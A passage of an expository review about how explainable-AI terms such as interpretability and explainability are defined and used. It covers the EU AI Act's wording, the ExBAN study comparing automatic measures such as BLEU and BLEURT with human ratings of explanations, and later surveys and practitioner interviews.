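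The EU's AI Act uses "interpret" and "explanations" in provisions about different people. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are organisations that use a system, such as a bank that has bought a credit-scoring model. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The bank would therefore interpret the model's output, and an applicant it refused would receive an explanation from the bank. This resembles the difference between interpreting something for oneself and explaining it to someone else.

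But the Act's list of definitions includes none of the survey's four terms, and a researcher could easily misread Article 13. The bank must be able to interpret the model's *output*, which doesn't necessarily mean anyone can understand how the model works. Lawyers and engineers who work on compliance will have to settle such questions, and a shared vocabulary would make that easier.

They have more time than the Act originally allowed. Both articles were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Article 13, but it is less clear whether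 it also delays Article 86, which is in a different part of the Act.

### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have no agreed vocabulary. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, cover roughly 409 brain-imaging studies and report that AI has no formal definition of "explainability" or "interpretability". Ebraheem and colleagues, who reviewed 30 studies of voice and speech in medicine, also find "no clear consensus" on the two terms.

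Both reviews nevertheless draw a similar distinction. They call a model interpretable if people can understand it directly, as with a small decision tree, and associate explainability with additional information about its decisions. This partly agrees with Clinciu and Hastie, who also think a model can be interpretable without an explanation. But Rahman and colleagues say the additional information usually comes from post-hoc methods, and the caption of the survey's diagram seems to exclude those.

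Even authors who draw this distinction find it hard to maintain. Rahman and colleagues then list post-hoc methods among the ways to achieve "model interpretability", and they use "interpretability" in the title of a review largely about deep networks people can't read directly.

AI companies have made another meaning of "interpretability" common. Their researchers often use the word for reverse-engineering neural networks, which means examining a trained network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. A decision tree is the standard example of an interpretable model in Ebraheem and colleagues' sense, but this research is about networks that are *not* interpretable in that sense. Its explanations would be post-hoc by the ISO/IEC draft's definition, because researchers analyse the network after training.

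People often call this work "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from other research, but the longer name has also caused confusion. *Mechanistic?*, by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024), identifies four uses of the name. The strictest requires a claim about cause and effect inside the model, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the name for a particular community of researchers, and others for interpretability research as a whole.

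## How have others, and the authors themselves, used it?

Graziani and colleagues used the survey mainly as a source of definitions. They compared how 16 works define "interpretable", "explainable", "transparent" and "intelligible", and the survey is one of four with an entry under every term. But most of the wording they credit to the survey comes from elsewhere. Their entry for "transparent" joins a phrase from research on recommender systems to one from the 2012 report on medical modelling. Their entry for "intelligible" begins with the Cambridge Dictionary's "clear enough to be understood". Under "interpretable", they record only that Clinciu and Hastie acknowledge several earlier definitions. None of the entries reflects the survey's Venn diagram.

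Graziani and colleagues list the survey among works that equate interpretability with explainability. They also write that it uses "intelligible" for models designed with interpretability constraints, but the survey says that a system can also become intelligible through explanations. Their introduction gives Lipton's paper as an example of using "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, but their next section lists it among papers that clearly distinguish the two. Anyone who classifies papers by how they use these words will probably make some mistakes like these, because authors rarely state their usage outright.

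### Measuring explanations

Clinciu and Hastie's later work took up the survey's closing remarks on evaluation more than its definitions. Drawing on research on dialogue systems, they had pointed out that automatic measures such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a generated text shares with a reference text, do not reflect human ratings. They expected that people would have to judge explanations, at least in the near term. After a 2020 abstract called "Let's Evaluate Explanations!", they worked with Arash Eshghi to test whether automatic measures could be used instead. They published the results in April 2021, citing the survey for the question.

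For the test, Clinciu and colleagues built ExBAN, a collection of written explanations of Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain events depend on one another. Its arrows usually run from causes to effects, and its probabilities let a program calculate, for instance, how likely a burglary is once an alarm has gone off. They used three textbook examples. In the first, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. In the second, cloud affects both the rain and a sprinkler, and either can wet the grass. In the third, the harvest and a subsidy affect a product's cost, which affects whether anyone buys it.

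The explanations came from 85 volunteers, who described in their own words how they interpreted the three diagrams. Most (70) rated their computing experience highly, but 39 had little experience of AI. They produced 250 usable explanations. A different group then rated explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity, after reading a short story that put each diagram in context. In one story, a couple who had installed an alarm in their new home were unsure whether they understood the diagram in its manual. The researchers kept the ratings of 56 of the 96 people.

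These raters often disagreed, and one person could find an explanation clear that another found very unclear. Clinciu and colleagues therefore counted ratings of 5 or more as good and lower ones as bad, and dropped any explanation if the two counts differed by at most one. This left 142 explanations. Agreement was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the sprinkler network, both figures were about 0.2. The results therefore cover the less contentious explanations, and even for these, the human ratings were not a very firm standard for judging the automatic measures.

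The researchers chose explanations with top marks on both scales as references. They then compared 11 automatic measures with the human ratings. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are based mainly on shared words. BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words in context, so it can match paraphrases. BLEURT also uses a language model, which its developers trained to imitate human judgements of text. The table gives some of the correlations across all three diagrams. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the explanations exactly as people did, and 0 would mean no relationship.

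| Measure | Compares | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | Single words | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-4 | Sequences of up to four words | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | Matched words, including some synonyms | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | Embeddings, with further training | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Clinciu and colleagues conclude that the embedding-based measures did better, which is true of the combined results. Their claim that these measures did best on all diagrams is too strong, because a version of ROUGE scored narrowly highest for clarity on the sprinkler network. The lead was also small in places. For informativeness, the best version of BLEU reached 0.33 against BLEURT's 0.39, and the researchers did not test whether the gap could be due to chance. Even 0.39 is a weak correlation, because its square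 is about 0.15, meaning that BLEURT's ranking accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in the human ranking.

BLEURT scores reflected some differences in quality between explanations but missed others. BLEURT gave 0.52 to "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake", which people rated 7 on both scales, and 0 to "Sensors = Alarm = prevention or ALERT", which they rated 1 on both. But it gave 0.65 to two explanations of the sprinkler network, one of which people rated 7 for clarity and the other 3, so a developer relying on BLEURT alone would have no reason to prefer the clearer one.

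An explanation can share most of its words with a good one and still be false. A sentence saying that the *burglary* is triggered by the *alarm* reverses cause and effect, but BLEU-1 would match nearly all its words to the correct sentence. The human ratings may also miss some errors, because Clinciu and colleagues describe informativeness as covering relevance or correctness but asked raters only how relevant the information was.

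The method is also hard to apply to black boxes. People can write a good reference text for the alarm network because they can read its diagram. To write one for a bank's deep network, they would first have to find out why it refused a loan, which is what the explanation was supposed to tell them. Clinciu and colleagues chose Bayesian networks partly because they are fairly easy to interpret, although the team also points out that researchers have used such networks to approximate deep learning.

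The ExBAN experiment makes little use of the survey's four terms. Clinciu and Hastie had expected evaluators to ask whether an explanation improved a system's intelligibility, interpretability and transparency, and whether the explanation's language was clear. The ExBAN raters judged clarity and informativeness instead. Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility suggests a more direct test, in which people read an explanation and then predict what happens to the grass if the sprinkler stays off. The experiment also blurs the survey's distinction between interpreting and explaining, because volunteers wrote down their interpretations of a diagram and the researchers treated these as explanations.

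A shorter workshop paper from Heriot-Watt, *I don't understand! Evaluation methods for natural language explanations* (2021), reviews how methods for evaluating generated text could apply to explanations. It also makes a preliminary comparison between the linguistic features of explanations of Bayesian networks and human ratings of those explanations. Such features could be more informative than an embedding-based score, which gives a developer little idea of what to improve. In the ExBAN data, Clinciu and colleagues had found that the numbers of nouns and coordinating conjunctions (words such as "and" and "or") correlated with people's judgements. This correlation is plausible for networks like these, since a good explanation has to name several causes and join them, but it gives less reason to expect that adding nouns would improve explanations in general.

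### How researchers evaluated explanations afterwards

Other researchers used the ExBAN result to choose a measure. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) examines models that decide how two sentences are related and explain their decision. For example, a model might decide that one sentence contradicts the other. The paper cites the higher correlations Clinciu and colleagues found as a reason to report BLEURT scores. It also includes a human evaluation, which was prudent because those correlations were still weak.

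*e-ViL* (2021) reports a less favourable result from a larger test, which compared automatic measures with human scores for 3,566 generated explanations of answers about images. The highest correlation on any dataset was 0.293. BERTScore was again among the best measures, but so was METEOR, which had done worst on informativeness in ExBAN. On one dataset, whose explanations tend to be more complex or speculative, BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant correlation with human judgement. The results therefore support the earlier criticism of BLEU more than they support any particular ranking of the alternatives.

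The explanations in that test show why fluent text is hard to score. One model had to explain why a picture contradicted the statement that people were flying kites at the beach. It wrote, "People can't be riding kites while they are flying kites." The sentence is grammatical and uses the right words but explains nothing. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) finds the same weakness more generally. On a question-answering task, BLEU and BERTScore results matched people's judgments of grammar well but clearly differed from their judgments of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. People approved of many explanations with low BLEU scores.

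By 2025, developers still had no standard way to evaluate explanations. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who build or study explainable language systems, ten in industry and five in universities. Some complained that nobody agrees on measures, and others that they lacked benchmarks for comparing the explanations different methods produce. Human-written explanations, which could serve as references, were often unavailable or too expensive. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used did not meet their needs.

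The interviewees also said a useful explanation must be easy to understand and faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually did. Similarity to a reference text cannot establish faithfulness. A human-written reference shows what a sensible person would say about a case, but a model may have reached its answer another way. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024, and most of the interviewees' projects involved classification, such as detecting hate speech. The interviewees had usually relied on post-hoc methods that score individual words, such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Dhaini and colleagues report that these methods become impractical for large language models because of the models' size and complexity.

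### Counting how people use the words

Researchers who evaluate generated text also use terms inconsistently. "Informativeness", for example, sometimes means much the same as "accuracy" or "adequacy". Clinciu and nine co-authors called for "evaluation sheets and standardised definitions" in the subtitle of *Twenty years of confusion in human evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020). Their argument is close to the survey's, but it concerns the words for a text's qualities rather than a model's.

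Clinciu and Hastie recommended an empirical analysis of research papers that use explainable AI terms, but left that systematic work to others. Two word counts already existed. One of them, *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017), searches papers from four research communities (computer vision, language processing, neural networks and symbolic reasoning) for words related to explanation, and finds that the communities differ in how often they use them. In the language-processing papers, explainability often appeared near "features", "examples" and "words", perhaps because those researchers tend to explain a decision by pointing to parts of the text.

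Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada also counted terms in 2018, in the same paper that the survey quotes for its description of XAI. According to *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, they found that "interpretability" and "explainability" were the two most popular terms, and that data scientists used "interpretability" more. Clinciu and Hastie could have cited this count to support their choice of terms, though it doesn't show what people mean by those terms, which was the subject of their survey.

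Later work has made the literature easier to search but has not settled what the terms mean. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) used keywords and manual selection to collect 5,199 papers. It found that terminology was still scattered but that researchers had begun to converge on common keywords. Researchers can share these keywords and still define them differently.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) counts the words in published definitions. "Transparency" appears eight times in the definitions of XAI and "interpretable" five times. "Interpretable" also appears three times in the definitions of explainability. The counts are small, but they suggest that researchers still define the survey's terms in terms of one another, much as the dictionaries do.

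Medical writing shows a similar mixture. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* reviews 33 papers, of which 29 discuss transparency, explainability, interpretability or explicability without clearly distinguishing them. The review says that in technical papers, by contrast, the terms "are not interchangeable", but many technical writers do interchange them.

The analysis that Clinciu and Hastie asked for would require reading each use of a term in context, across a sample of papers, and recording its sense. These studies instead count words, count keywords in definitions, or judge a set of papers as a whole.

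The interviews are more informative about meaning, but they cover far fewer people. Dhaini and colleagues asked their 15 experts to define explainability and interpretability, and whether the words were interchangeable. Seven said they were. Yet ten said that explainability concerns a model's output or decision, regardless of what happens inside the model, and ten said that interpretability concerns the model itself and how it works inside. Since seven and ten add up to more than 15, at least two experts called the words interchangeable but also defined explainability in terms of outputs or decisions. Some experts evidently recognise a distinction without thinking that everyone has to observe it.

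The people in industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics. One group had only ten people and the other five, so this difference could easily be due to who agreed to take part. Most of the experts wanted common definitions, and Dhaini and colleagues recommend that the field develop them. In the rest of their paper, they use "explainability" to cover both terms.
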